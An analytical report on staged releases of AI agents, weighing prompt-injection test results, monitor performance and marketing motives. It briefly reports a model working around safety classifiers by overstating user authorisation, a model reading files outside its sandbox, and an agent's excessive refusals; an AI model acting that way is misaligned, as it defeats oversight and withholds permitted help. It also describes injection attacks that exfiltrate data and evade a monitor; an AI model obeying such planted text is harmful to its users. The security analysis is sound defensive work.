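OpenAI first measured ordinary mistakes, with no attacker involved. It tested the model without safeguards on 100 tasks like those it expected from users, such as buying things and managing email. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within minutes, but the other five were harder to undo or potentially severe. One of those five was an email to the wrong person, and another was a medication reminder with the wrong date.

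OpenAI's main remedy was to train the model to ask the user to confirm before it finished a purchase, sent an email or did anything else with lasting effects. On 607 test tasks, the trained model asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. OpenAI estimated that these confirmations cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%.

OpenAI tested prompt injection on 31 scenarios. The attacks made the agent do what the attacker wanted 62% of the time with no safeguards, 47% when OpenAI only added written instructions to the model, and 23% with the final model. Staff reviewed the final model's failures by hand and found only one truly concerning. OpenAI had picked scenarios that fooled earlier versions, so the test contained only attacks it already knew about, and the 23% rate is not an estimate of how often a typical attack would work.

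The 23% figure excludes a second defence, a monitor that watches the screen and pauses Operator when it detects a suspected injection. The monitor caught 76 of 77 attack attempts that OpenAI collected from red-teaming sessions. After one of those sessions turned up new attacks, OpenAI raised the share the monitor caught from 79% to 99% in a day, though a monitor will naturally do well on attacks that staff have just adjusted it to catch.

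The monitor also flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about one in 300. If false alarms occurred at random, a task with 30 screens would have about a 10% chance of an unnecessary pause. If one screen in 10,000 contained a planted instruction, the monitor would raise about 34 false alarms for each real attack it caught, and people might learn to dismiss the warning. OpenAI reported that 90% of the monitor's alarms were correct, but it measured this on a test set built around attacks, and the figure would be much lower where attacks are rare.

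If the model and the monitor failed independently, about one attack in 335 would get past both. But their failures may not be independent, because attackers can keep rewriting an attack until it gets past both.

By May 2025, when OpenAI moved Operator to a version of o3, the attack success rate on the same test had fallen three points to 20% (OpenAI, 2025). The test had 31 scenarios, so the drop amounts to about one scenario, and four months of limited access had not clearly changed the result. The monitor, which OpenAI called the primary defence, had not changed. Confirmations improved a little more, with the new model asking for them 94% of the time and before every financial transaction in the test.

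OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card*, published in July 2025 with the agent that replaced Operator, reports mixed results. The new agent ignored 95% of irrelevant instructions in the visual browser, up from 89% for Operator on o3. It was slightly worse at resisting attempts to steal information already in the conversation (78% against 80%) and clearly worse when the attack required it to fetch the information first (67% against 75%). OpenAI was about to give the new agent to Plus subscribers when it published these results.

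These figures measure the model's own behaviour, without the monitors. At launch, OpenAI also turned off ChatGPT's memory, so that an attacker could not extract what the chatbot remembered about a user, and limited what the agent could download through its command line. These restrictions may have made up for the weaker results, but OpenAI did not publish an attack success rate for the whole system.

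### Claude for Chrome's test results

Before its pilot of Claude for Chrome, Anthropic ran 123 test attacks covering 29 scenarios, with the agent allowed to take most actions without asking for approval. New safeguards reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 23.6% to 11.2%. In one attack that succeeded without them, Claude obeyed an email that told it to delete the user's messages. On a separate set of four attack types specific to browsers, such as form fields invisible to people, the safeguards reduced the rate from 35.7% to zero. Anthropic did not say how many attacks were in that set.

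Even at 11.2%, the browser agent's attack success rate was lower than that of Anthropic's existing computer-use feature, which any developer had been able to use for ten months. Yet Anthropic limited the browser agent to far fewer users. This is defensible, because a shopper's browser is full of logged-in accounts, whereas Anthropic had told developers to use isolated machines. The attack success rate therefore did not by itself determine how many people got access.

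In November 2025, Anthropic tested the extension with an automated attacker that combined techniques known to work and had 100 attempts in each test environment. Claude Sonnet 4 with the original safeguards had an attack success rate of 10.7%. Improving the safeguards alone lowered the rate to 2.0%, while switching to the new Claude Opus 4.5 alone lowered it to 7.6%. With both changes, the rate was 1.4%. Most of the reduction came from the safeguards, which Anthropic had hoped to refine through the pilot.

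Anthropic wrote that even 1% "represents meaningful risk". A later test suggests that the risk was larger than the November figure implied. In August 2026, Anthropic reported results against stronger attacks from professional red teamers. Opus 4.5, with the strongest safeguards available when subscribers gained access in November 2025, failed against 16.7% of the attacks that reached it. That is about 12 times the November figure, though the ratio is rough because the tests also differed in other ways.

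Anthropic found this gap by using better attackers. Limited access would have exposed it only if attackers of that quality had targeted the pilot.

### The figures from 2026

Attack success rates fell steeply during 2026, at least for Anthropic's models. In February, according to VentureBeat, a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 in a computer-use environment succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Given 200 attempts, attackers succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

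The table's results for two Anthropic models come from the company's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1. Each percentage is the share of all attempts that succeeded.

| Setting | Test | Model | Without added safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | 110 scenarios, 10 attempts each | Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 0% |
| Browser | 110 scenarios, 10 attempts each | Fable 5 | 6.04% | 0.09% |
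| Computer use | 14 scenarios, 200 attempts each | Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Computer use | 14 scenarios, 200 attempts each | Fable 5 | 2.50% | 1.93% |
| Coding, with a new and stronger attacker | 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Coding, with a new and stronger attacker | 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | Fable 5 | 86.87% | 34.09% |

Attacks on Fable 5.1 in computer-use tests succeeded twice in 2,800 attempts, but the coding results give reason for caution about that figure. In February, VentureBeat reported that no attack on Opus 4.6 in a coding environment had succeeded. By September, the security firm Gray Swan had trained its automated attacker for longer and on more kinds of attack. With the safeguards off, the attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 at least once in 38 of 40 coding scenarios. Anthropic considers this attacker more powerful than a real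 one because it trained on the test scenarios. Nobody has reported results for an attacker with the same advantages against a browser agent.

A standard test of known attacks changed in the same way. Gray Swan's benchmark uses attacks from public competitions and measures how often an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts. The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 at its release in July. In September, after Gray Swan had added new scenarios and attacks, the same model's rate was 4.8%. Fable 5.1 did better, at 1.0% overall, but its rate in computer-use scenarios was 4.1%, far higher than in coding or other tool use.

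Older models can also remain part of a new product. When certain classifiers block a request to Fable 5.1, an earlier Claude model answers instead. Of the 29 browser attacks that succeeded in a test of Fable 5.1 without safeguards, 20 succeeded against Opus 4.8, which handled about 11% of the attempts. In a different test of known techniques, with safeguards on, Anthropic puts the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 below 0.08%.

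OpenAI's newest comparable figures, from August 2026, are for the GPT-5.6 models. In its tests of instructions hidden in web pages, emails and files, attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Comparing these numbers with Anthropic's doesn't show which company's agents are safer, because each company wrote its own attacks. The Gray Swan benchmark allows a fairer comparison, and Claude models did much better on it than their competitors. The best competitor, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an attack success rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts.

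### How much a quiet pilot can prove

If a company gives an agent to 1,000 people who each set it five tasks a day, it will complete 150,000 tasks in 30 days. Even if nothing goes wrong in that time, the true failure rate may still be above zero.

If each task fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of no failures in 150,000 tasks is (1 − *p*) raised to the power 150,000. The highest failure rate reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%. For a large number of tasks *n*, that rate is very close to 3/*n*, a shortcut called the rule of three. Here it gives 3/150,000, or one failure in 50,000 tasks.

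A failure rate of one in 50,000 is low for a pilot, but it would produce 1,000 failures a day if the agent became popular and carried out 50 million tasks a day. The company can conclude from the pilot, with 95% confidence, only that it should expect no more than 1,000 a day. To lower that limit to one failure a day, the company would need 150 million tasks without a failure, which would take the same 1,000 people about 82 years.

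Claude for Chrome's cap of 1,000 users lasted 21 days. Even if each user had run five tasks a day without a failure, the company could have ruled out only failure rates above one in 35,000 tasks. Ten thousand users could complete as many tasks in about two days. This is a good argument for widening a pilot in steps, because each larger group can reveal rarer failures than the last, as long as the company waits long enough to see them.

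The calculation also assumes that somebody notices every failure. If the company hears of only one failure in ten, a pilot with no reported failures is compatible with a rate of about one in 5,000, or 10,000 failures a day at the larger scale. Injections are especially easy to miss because an agent that has forwarded a confidential email can still finish the user's task and report that all went well.

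Attackers weaken the inference much further, because they choose their targets. Suppose a criminal plants an instruction on a page that 100,000 people visit. If one visitor in 100,000 uses the agent, the criminal can expect to reach one victim, who may not be logged in to anything valuable. If one in ten uses it, the same page could reach 10,000. The work is the same in both cases, so the criminal has reason to wait until the agent is popular.

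A month without attacks in a small pilot may therefore show only that nobody tried to attack the agent. In November 2025, ten months after releasing Operator, OpenAI had still not seen attackers make significant use of prompt injection. Previews that ended before then took place when such attacks were unusually rare.

In Anthropic's September browser test, none of 1,100 attack attempts succeeded with the safeguards on. If every attempt were independent, that would rule out a success rate above about 0.27%. But the attempts came from only 110 scenarios. If an attack tends to work either repeatedly or never in a given scenario, the upper limit is closer to 2.7%.

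### What users added to internal testing

Most of the published safety evidence came from testers. OpenAI had found Operator's typical mistakes, and measured how often it failed to ask for confirmation, before anyone outside the company had paid for it. The egg purchase that surprised the Washington Post's columnist was the kind of failure that was predictable from those tests. An agent that asks for confirmation 92% of the times it should will go ahead without asking about once in every 12 or 13. The columnist's account made the consequences much easier to picture.

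OpenAI may have used complaints like his to improve the agent, though it did not say so. By May, Operator asked for confirmation before every financial transaction in the tests, but extra training on the original test tasks could have produced the same result. Across all actions that needed confirmation, the agent improved little. When OpenAI compared three generations in July, the original Operator asked 90.8% of the time, the o3 version 92.1% and ChatGPT agent 91.0%. OpenAI thought the last figure was an underestimate.

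Users are well placed to reveal excessive caution. Subscribers who complain about a refusal also show the company which harmless tasks matter to them. OpenAI had deliberately made Operator refuse more than necessary at first. On a standard set of questions, it avoided needless refusals only 55% of the time, compared with 90% for GPT-4o, the chatbot model it was built on. On OpenAI's tests of agent tasks, the rate of needless refusals fell from 30% to 13% between January and May. Again, OpenAI did not say how much of this drop was due to users.

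Anthropic has said more explicitly that it learned about attacks from real use. By August 2026 it was training Claude against a library of attacks from its own automated attackers, outside red teamers and monitoring of the product in use. When a new attack succeeds against a current model, Anthropic adds it to the library. This is the best evidence that widening access helped to improve the defences, because real attackers may try things that testers have not thought of. But Anthropic did not say how many attacks came from each source, so monitoring could have supplied half the library or only a handful of examples.

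In November 2025, Anthropic attributed the improvements since the pilot began to training on simulated web pages, better classifiers and human red teamers. It did not mention any findings from the pilot's users. Those users may well have contributed to the classifiers, as Anthropic had planned, but the company could have made the other two improvements without releasing the agent to anyone.

Some rare behaviour appears only after a lot of use. While monitoring Claude's use inside the company, Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 sometimes worked around safety classifiers, in some cases by overstating what the user had authorised. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored, and a test with a few hundred tasks would probably miss something that rare. These users were staff, however, so a company with thousands of employees can learn some of these lessons before it releases an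 agent to customers.

Employees at an AI company are less useful for learning what customers do. They know what a prompt injection looks like, and they probably don't ask an agent to renew a parking permit on a badly designed council website. The strongest case for a preview is that the company can learn which tasks people set, which sites they visit and how they respond to warnings, and then write better tests. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic published much of this information from its previews, so the benefit is plausible but hard to check.

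### What outside researchers found

Security researcher Johann Rehberger paid $200 for a month of ChatGPT Pro to test Operator. *ChatGPT Operator*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, describes how text on a public web page could take control of the agent. He got Operator to open other sites where the user was logged in, copy private details such as an email or home address, and send them to an outside server. The attack worked on several well-known sites.

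Rehberger got around the safeguards by finding actions they did not flag as risky. When he tried to make Operator submit a change to a user's account, it generally stopped to ask for confirmation. One early attempt succeeded without confirmation, but he could not repeat it. He concluded that the defences were probabilistic and reduced the risk without removing it.

Rehberger's results qualify the monitor's score of 76 out of 77. OpenAI measured the monitor on a fixed collection of attacks, while Rehberger could watch what triggered it and try something else. He also noticed that when he set off the monitor, waited a few days and tried again, his new attempts often worked at first. He had refined the attacks in the meantime, so OpenAI may still have learned from the first ones. But the pattern is surprising given the system card's description of close monitoring and a safeguard that staff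 could update within a day.

Rehberger sent OpenAI details and videos of the problem about three weeks before he published. His demonstrations kept working quite reliably for roughly two weeks after his report, and then the specific attack stopped working. OpenAI did not tell him what it had changed, and he thought other ways around the defences very likely remained.

This is the clearest example of a limited release working as OpenAI had intended. A researcher found a serious fault while only Pro subscribers in the United States had the agent, and OpenAI appears to have fixed that version of it before Operator reached other countries or cheaper plans. If everyone with a ChatGPT account had been able to use Operator, the fault would have exposed many more people during those two weeks.

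The $200 price also limited who could look for such faults, since a student may find it harder to justify than an established researcher would. Researchers in Berlin could not subscribe to Operator at all in its first weeks. Anthropic's computer-use beta cost less to examine because any developer could buy a few dollars' worth of requests. Rehberger also tested that beta and showed that an attacker could use it to take remote control of the computer Claude was operating.

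A company can limit the number of users without shutting out researchers. It could give free access to people anywhere who have reported faults before, along with test accounts that contain no real data. OpenAI did something similar before launch with red teamers it chose, but a company that selects its own critics may leave out people who would have looked for faults it didn't expect. Anthropic includes Claude Duet in its public bug bounty programme, which pays people for reporting security faults, but researchers may still have trouble getting access to the agent without a US subscription and a place from the waitlist.

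Outsiders find problems that companies miss, even in the most advanced models. During tests of Fable 5.1, one of Anthropic's partners caught the model reading files outside the isolated environment it was supposed to stay in. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not found this in its own evaluations.

### Whether safety results came before wider access

The table compares the main steps in which more people gained access with the safety results that the companies had published by then.

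| Date | Who gained access | Safety results |
|---|---|---|
| February and March 2025 | Pro subscribers outside the US (Operator) | The rates from January |
| March 2025 | Selected developers (Operator's model) | A description of further red teaming, without attack success rates |
| July 2025 | Plus and Team subscribers (ChatGPT agent) | New rates at launch, worse than Operator's on two tests of data theft |
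| September 2025 | 10,000 Max subscribers, then everyone left on the waitlist (Claude for Chrome) | No lower rate announced |
| 24 November 2025 | All Max subscribers (Claude for Chrome) | New, much lower rates at the same time |
| 18 December 2025 | All paid plans (Claude for Chrome) | The November rates, 24 days old |
| August 2026 | General availability (Claude in Chrome) | New rates of 0% to 0.3% for current models with all safeguards |
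| 2 December 2026 | Plus and Business Standard (Dots) | OpenAI cited reliability and efficiency when it explained the change |

The November 2025 expansion of Claude for Chrome best fits the argument that staged release serves safety, because Anthropic published the lower attack success rates it had said it wanted. But Anthropic had expanded access in September without them, and stronger attacks in 2026 showed how much the November test had missed.

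OpenAI's release of ChatGPT agent fits this pattern least well. The company published its test results, including the unfavourable ones. A reader could reasonably accept OpenAI's view that the new restrictions and monitors were enough, but no one would have given the agent to more people based on the test scores alone.

Google and Perplexity did not tie wider access to Project Mariner and Comet to a test result at all.

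A company can also rely on old safety results when it releases a new product. When OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, it mostly referred readers with questions about prompt injection to the ChatGPT agent card from July. In *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, Willison (2025) called this lack of detail his biggest complaint about the launch. Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security, posted a fuller explanation soon after the browser's release.

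Publishing results on launch day lets people judge the company's reasoning, but it has a similar drawback, because outside researchers can't test the claims before the larger group starts using the agent. Rehberger needed access to Operator to find what the card had missed. If a company published its results and gave researchers the new version two or three weeks before each expansion, they could report faults while only the smaller group was exposed.

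## How far previews and waitlists served as marketing

Companies have said they limit access to agents to keep them safe, learn from early use and manage computing power, but limits can also help them sell. The marketing explanation makes three claims: scarcity makes people want an agent more, early access persuades them to buy expensive plans, and a preview label lets a company get publicity for an unfinished product while excusing its faults. Any one of these can be true without the others. A restriction can also work as marketing even if the company didn't intend it to.

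### Scarcity and desire

Marketing researchers have long held that people value a useful thing more when it is hard to get. Barton, Zlatevska and Oppewal (2022), in *Scarcity tactics in marketing*, combined 416 results from 131 studies that compared reactions to products with and without a sign of scarcity. Scarcity raised the intention to buy by 0.31 standard deviations. This means that roughly 62% of the people who saw a sign of scarcity were keener to buy than the average person who did not, compared with 50% if scarcity had no effect.

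A product can be scarce because the supplier limits it, as with a limited edition, or because too many people want it. Barton and colleagues found that for practical products, those bought to get something done, excess demand raised the intention to buy by 0.41 standard deviations, while suppliers' limits had no detectable effect. *A Meta-Analysis on the Effects of Product Scarcity* likewise found that excess demand encouraged buying more than restricted supply did.

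An agent that files expense claims is mostly a practical product. If these findings carry over, capping a pilot at 1,000 users does little to make people want the agent, but announcing that two million people are waiting for it may do a good deal.

Early access can also signal status, since people post screenshots of what an agent did for them. Limits set by suppliers do work when other people can see a product in use, with an effect of 0.49. Scarcity had about twice the effect for little-known brands that it had for familiar ones, so a start-up has more to gain from it than OpenAI does.

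This evidence is only indirectly relevant to AI agents. Just ten of the results concerned suppliers' limits on practical products. Of the 193 results on intention to buy, 178 came from hypothetical situations and 152 from samples of students. These results record what participants said they would buy rather than what they bought.

### Selling an expensive plan by delaying the cheap one

Economists use the word versioning for selling several versions of a product at different prices, so that buyers sort themselves by how much they are willing to pay. A company can make the cheaper version worse simply by releasing it later. Shapiro and Varian (1998), in *Policy*, a set of notes to their book on the economics of information, illustrate this with a gossip newsletter:

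- 100 impatient readers would pay $20 for an issue on Wednesday, but only $5 for it on Friday.
- 1,000 patient readers would pay $6 on Wednesday and $5 on Friday.

The best single price is $6, which brings in $6,600 from all 1,100 readers. If the publisher instead charges $20 on Wednesday and $5 on Friday, it takes $2,000 from the impatient readers and $5,000 from the patient ones, or $7,000 in total.

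The same method works with subscriptions. Suppose 1,000 people pay $20 a month for a chatbot, and 20 of them would move to a $200 plan to get the company's new agent now, while the rest would wait. If the company adds the agent to the $20 plan, it still collects $20,000 a month. If it reserves the agent for the $200 plan, it collects $19,600 from the 980 who stay and $4,000 from the 20 who upgrade. Upgrades by 2% of subscribers therefore raise monthly revenue by 18%, to $23,600.

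The gain disappears if 180 of the people waiting cancel. They are more likely to cancel when a competitor offers a similar agent for less, so a company delaying access for revenue has a reason to stop delaying when rivals launch.

Delay is one way to make what economists call a damaged good. *Damaged Goods* (Deneckere and McAfee, 1996) describes many manufacturers that deliberately made part of their output worse to charge two prices. *Pricing Damaged Goods* (McAfee, 2007) gives the example of Sharp, which made two versions of a DVD player by hiding a control on one of them.

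McAfee proved that selling a damaged version is unprofitable when it is worth the same fraction of the full version to everybody. In the newsletter example, waiting until Friday reduces the issue's value by 75% for impatient readers and about 17% for patient readers. If it instead reduced the value by one-sixth for both groups, impatient readers would value the Friday issue at $16.67. Because they could buy it for $5, the publisher could charge them no more than $8.33 on Wednesday. Its revenue would fall to $5,833, less than it earned from a single price.

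Early access to an agent probably meets McAfee's condition. Enthusiasts pay partly to have the agent before other people, and they lose that benefit completely if they wait. Someone with only a mild interest loses much less.

Whether delay harms buyers depends on what the company would otherwise have done. In the newsletter example, the 1,000 patient readers each lose $1 of value so that the publisher can gain $400. But Shapiro and Varian also consider the reverse case, with 1,000 impatient readers and 100 patient ones. A publisher with a single price would then charge $20 and ignore the patient readers, so the Friday edition lets it serve people who would otherwise have had nothing. Buyers on a $20 plan benefit in a similar way from getting an agent late if the company could not have afforded to offer it on that plan from the start.

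The theory fits agents imperfectly because it applies best to goods like newsletters, which cost almost nothing to copy. *When Is Versioning Optimal for Information Goods?* also assumes that a better version costs no more to supply. Each step an agent takes costs money, so keeping it off a $20 plan saves computing power as well as protecting sales of the $200 plan. The theory better fits OpenAI's decision to test suggested messages for Codex on Pro subscribers first, because a short suggestion presumably costs very little.

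### Publicity for an unfinished product

A preview lets a company take credit for an advance while warning people not to expect too much. In one sentence of its Operator announcement, OpenAI wrote that the underlying model was at an early stage and had set new records on two browser-use tests. After listing Operator's safeguards, it added that "no system is flawless and this is still a research preview".

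Users need that warning, and nothing suggests it was insincere. But people who could not try Operator had to rely on OpenAI's account, the first reviews and the praise of its partners. Instacart's chief product officer, Daniel Danker, called Operator a "technological breakthrough" in the same announcement, and Instacart stood to gain from an agent that orders groceries.

Previews attract journalists, who report failures as well as successes, and the preview label excuses those failures less than a company might hope. Operator was a research preview when it mistakenly bought eggs for a Washington Post columnist, and he still wrote about the mistake in the newspaper.

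Publicity can also determine when a company launches an agent. A source at OpenAI told Forlini that the company froze most major launches for two weeks before its DevDay conference to announce everything there. Dots were the main attraction among more than 20 new products. This is good evidence that OpenAI chose the date for attention, but it does not explain why only some subscribers could have a dot afterwards.

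### Manus and its invitation codes

Manus is an agent that runs on cloud computers, where it browses the web, analyses data and writes reports. The Chinese-founded start-up Butterfly Effect launched it on 5 March 2025 with a demonstration video, and only people with an invitation code could use it.

The company behind Manus had given some technology influencers early access. After they posted their impressions, so many people visited the website that it crashed, according to KrASIA's *The next DeepSeek*. Within days, the official Manus Discord group had more than 138,000 members, according to EMEA Tribune's *Manus probably isn’t China’s second ‘DeepSeek moment’*.

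People with codes began offering them for sale. Global Times' *China’s latest AI agent Manus captures global attention following DeepSeek buzz* gave prices from 999 to 50,000 yuan, or about $137 to $6,900. China Daily reported that codes were reselling for nearly 100,000 yuan on Xianyu, a second-hand trading site. The highest figures may be only asking prices, since neither report establishes how many codes sold or at what price.

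Anyone who bought at those prices would have overpaid. By the end of March, Manus was selling a subscription for $39 a month, according to Bloomberg Law's *China's Manus Turns Its AI Agent Into a $39 Subscription* (2025), so $6,900 would have paid for almost 15 years.

Some critics dismissed the excitement as a "marketing frenzy". Zhang Tao, who led the product, replied on 6 March that the company had never set aside money for marketing and had used invitations only because its servers could not handle more people (KrASIA). According to Wu, in *Manus*, Zhang had also written that the team provided only "demo-level server resources" because it had not expected such a response. An employee told Global Times that the company had nothing to do with the sale of invitation codes.

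Manus's costs support Zhang's account. Juro Osawa reported for The Information, in *Salesforce and Manus Show the High Cost of Agents*, that Manus was paying Anthropic an average of $2 per task for its models and was not yet charging users. Manus said two million people were on the waiting list. If each had run one task a day, Manus would have owed Anthropic about $4 million a day.

In April the start-up behind Manus reportedly raised $75 million at a valuation of about $500 million, five times its previous one, according to SiliconANGLE's *Chinese startup behind Manus reportedly raises $75M in funding* (2025). At $4 million a day, that money would have lasted about 19 days, so the company could not have given everybody free access in March.

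Scarcity still worked as marketing for Manus, and the company contributed to this. It gave influencers early access, which its shortage of servers did not require. It also announced the length of its waiting list, which signalled excess demand, a signal Barton and colleagues found effective for practical products. Zhang's denial is compatible with this, since free codes and a post about the waiting list need no marketing budget.

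The company probably did not plan to profit directly from the shortage, since it did not sell access at first and resellers collected the money. Attention from investors may have been more valuable. Scarcity does not fully explain the higher valuation, however, because the agent also impressed people who knew the field. The policy researcher Dean Ball called it the "most sophisticated computer using AI".

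An investor told Wu that Manus would manage access carefully to prevent overloaded servers and damage to its reputation. An unreliable agent with fewer users produces fewer public failures, which protects the company's reputation whether or not it protects users.

Manus dropped its waiting list on 12 May 2025 (13 May in China), in an announcement that Apidog (2025) reproduced. TechNode's *Chinese AI agent platform Manus opens public registrations* (2025) reported that everyone would get one free task a day, worth 300 credits. PYMNTS's *AI Agent Developer Manus Adds Mobile App and Subscription Plans* reported that the $39 plan included 3,900 credits a month, so a free task was worth $3 at the subscription price.

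If a task still cost Manus $2, a person who used the free allowance every day would have cost it about $60 a month. Either the cost had fallen, Manus expected most people to use the agent rarely, or it was spending investors' money to attract users. Manus opened access 17 days after the reports of new funding, which suggests that a start-up may lift a restriction because it has more cash, even if its agent is no cheaper to run.

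Meta bought Manus in December 2025, but Beijing blocked the $2 billion deal on national security grounds, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). By September 2026, Manus was operating independently again under its founders (TechNode, *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses*, 2026).

### Predictions that separate the explanations

A company that restricts access mainly for marketing would probably seek publicity before most people can use the agent, admit those who pay most, and widen access when rivals launch. A company concerned mainly with safety would probably publish a condition for wider access and meet it before admitting more people. If a company is rationing computing power, it would probably widen access when the agent becomes cheaper to run.

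The table compares these predictions with what happened. "Possible" means that the dates fit but nothing else connects the events.

| Agent | Publicity before wide access | Highest payers first | Opened as rivals launched | Published safety condition met | Opened as costs fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's computer-use beta | No, developers got access the same day | No | No restriction to lift | None published | No restriction to lift |
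| Operator | Yes, about 25 weeks before Plus subscribers got its successor | Yes | Possible, eight days after Comet's release | Vague condition, not shown to be met | Unknown |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes, about 16 weeks before all paid plans | Yes, with a cap and waitlist | Unknown | Vague condition, with lower attack rates only from November | Unknown |
| Comet | Yes, about 12 weeks before free access | Yes, then free to all | Possible, amid reports of an OpenAI browser | None found | Unknown |
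| Manus | Yes, about 10 weeks before open registration | No, invitations first | Unknown | None found | Unknown, but it had new funding |
| Dots | Yes, about 9 weeks before Plus subscribers | Yes | Possible, six weeks after Claude Duet | None found | Yes |

Five of the six agents got publicity before wide access, but this does little to show whether the companies limited access for marketing. Any company that announces a limited release gets publicity first, whatever its reason. Manus gave influencers early access, which is better evidence of marketing because the company chose people who would publicize the agent.

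The timing of rivals' launches is also a weak test, because there were so many of them. Comet, ChatGPT agent, Claude for Chrome, the free version of Comet and Google's computer-use model for developers all came out in the 90 days from 9 July to 7 October 2025. Every date in that period was within 20 days of one of those releases, so a company that ignored its competitors would still have seemed to be responding to them.

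Competition may have mattered more for Dots. In *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide*, Faisal (2026) argues that OpenAI timed the December expansion to reach European consumers before Meta's Muse or Claude Duet did. But OpenAI's models had also just become cheaper to run, and either reason could have been enough to prompt the expansion.

The best evidence for the marketing explanation is that four of the six agents went first to people on expensive plans. But rationing could produce the same order, because those subscribers bring in more money to cover the computing. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, asked Sam Altman why only Pro subscribers had Dots. Altman answered that Dots needed a lot of computing power and that a limited release would help OpenAI and its users learn how people use them. He did not mention selling Pro subscriptions, though a chief executive would be unlikely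 to volunteer that motive.

Keverenge (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* that getting a dot on a personal account meant buying Pro, which gave people a reason to upgrade. But OpenAI could have reserved Dots for its most expensive plan, at $500, if it had wanted them mainly to sell that plan.

OpenAI announced and later cancelled a cut to its $200 plan. The cut would have halved the amount of Work and Codex in the plan, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘A new renaissance of creativity’*. Forlini saw the cut as an attempt to move heavy users to the $500 plan.

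These tests support the safety explanation least. No company published a precise condition and then met it before admitting more people, although some may have used conditions they kept private. Only Dots clearly fit the rationing prediction, but the cost of running most of the other agents is unknown, so rationing could explain more of the cases in the table.

### When selling and caution point the same way

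A company's safety reason for limiting a release can be true even if the company also wants to sell the product. A high price keeps the number of exposed users small even if the company chose it for profit, and a company that sincerely wanted a small, demanding group of testers might choose the customers who pay it most.

Restrictions that cost a company sales are more informative about its motives, because marketing does not explain them well. Anthropic would have sold more Max subscriptions by giving every subscriber Claude for Chrome immediately than by capping the pilot at 1,000 users. The cap is therefore good evidence of another motive, plausibly Anthropic's stated concern about prompt injection, although it lasted only three weeks and so cost the company little.

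OpenAI presumably lost some Pro sales by withholding Operator from Europe. Its November 2026 test of Dots on selected Plus accounts gave those users less reason to upgrade to Pro.

Google used Project Mariner to promote its new Ultra plan, which is clearer evidence of a sales motive. Google may also have welcomed a small audience for a research prototype.

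## Whether staging slowed the spread of agents

Staging delays some people's access to a particular product, and launch dates show by how long. It is harder to establish whether staging reduces the number of people using any agent. Someone who cannot get Operator may use Manus instead, so a researcher would need usage figures from several companies and an estimate of how many people would have used agents without the restrictions.

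Staging might also delay when agents are allowed to do more, such as signing in to accounts or working overnight unattended. To test this, a researcher would need to compare when agents gained each permission in products released in stages and in products open to everyone from the start.

### How long people waited

| What people waited for | Start | End | Days | Source for the dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
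| Operator, after Anthropic's open beta | 22 October 2024 | 23 January 2025 | 93 | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| ChatGPT agent, after Operator's launch on Pro | 23 January 2025 | 17 July 2025 | 175 | OpenAI |
| Manus without an invitation | 5 March 2025 | 12 May 2025 | 68 | Apidog for the opening |
| Comet without a Max plan or invitation | 9 July 2025 | 2 October 2025 | 85 | TestingCatalog |
| Claude for Chrome on every paid plan | 26 August 2025 | 18 December 2025 | 114 | Anthropic's release notes |
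| Cowork on Pro, after Max | January 2026 | January 2026 | 4 | Anthropic's release notes |
| ChatGPT Work on Plus, web and mobile | 9 July 2026 | July 2026 | A few, as planned | OpenAI |
| Dots on Plus, after Pro | 29 September 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 64 | OpenAI |
| Claude Duet without a waitlist | 21 October 2026 | Not by 12 November | At least 22 | Anthropic's release notes |

The 93 days before Operator's release measure Anthropic's head start, since OpenAI had no agent of this kind on sale to restrict. The 175-day figure also needs qualifying, because Plus subscribers never got Operator itself and instead waited for a more capable successor.

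The waits that began in 2025 lasted between 68 and 175 days, and those that began in 2026 have been shorter so far. There are too few cases to call this a trend, and Duet's wait may turn out to be long. OpenAI's record is also mixed. In July 2025 it planned to extend ChatGPT agent from Pro to Plus within days, but more than a year later it took 64 days to do the same with Dots.

How new an agent was may explain the differences in how long wider access took better than its year of release does. The Decoder wrote that ChatGPT Work looked mostly like a rebrand of Codex for office work. OpenAI released it on all plans at once through its desktop app, though Plus subscribers had to wait for it on the web and on phones. Anthropic's Cowork also grew out of the company's programming agent. Operator, Claude for Chrome and Dots were each a new kind of agent for their company's customers, and wider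 access to them took months.

### What people could use in the meantime

When OpenAI released Operator, programmers already had access to Anthropic's computer-use beta, and some companies were building the beta into their products. Anthropic reported that Replit, which makes programming tools, was using it to check apps while Replit's agent was still writing them. A Replit customer could therefore benefit from the beta without signing up for it.

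Manus gave people who could not program a similar capability, and it opened registration to everyone 66 days before OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent. Before Manus opened, a person who could not program, had no invitation code and could not pay $200 a month probably had few good options.

Free software also filled some of the gap. Browser Use, published in late 2024, is a library that lets programmers connect a language model to a web browser. OpenClaw, released in November 2025, is a program that people run on their own machines and instruct through chat apps. Shipper (2026), who tested Dots before their launch, compared them with OpenClaw in *Vibe Check* because both keep working over time and remember what came before. OpenClaw also seems to have drawn people away from a restricted product, Project Mariner, since Android Authority gave the move towards such tools as one likely reason it ended.

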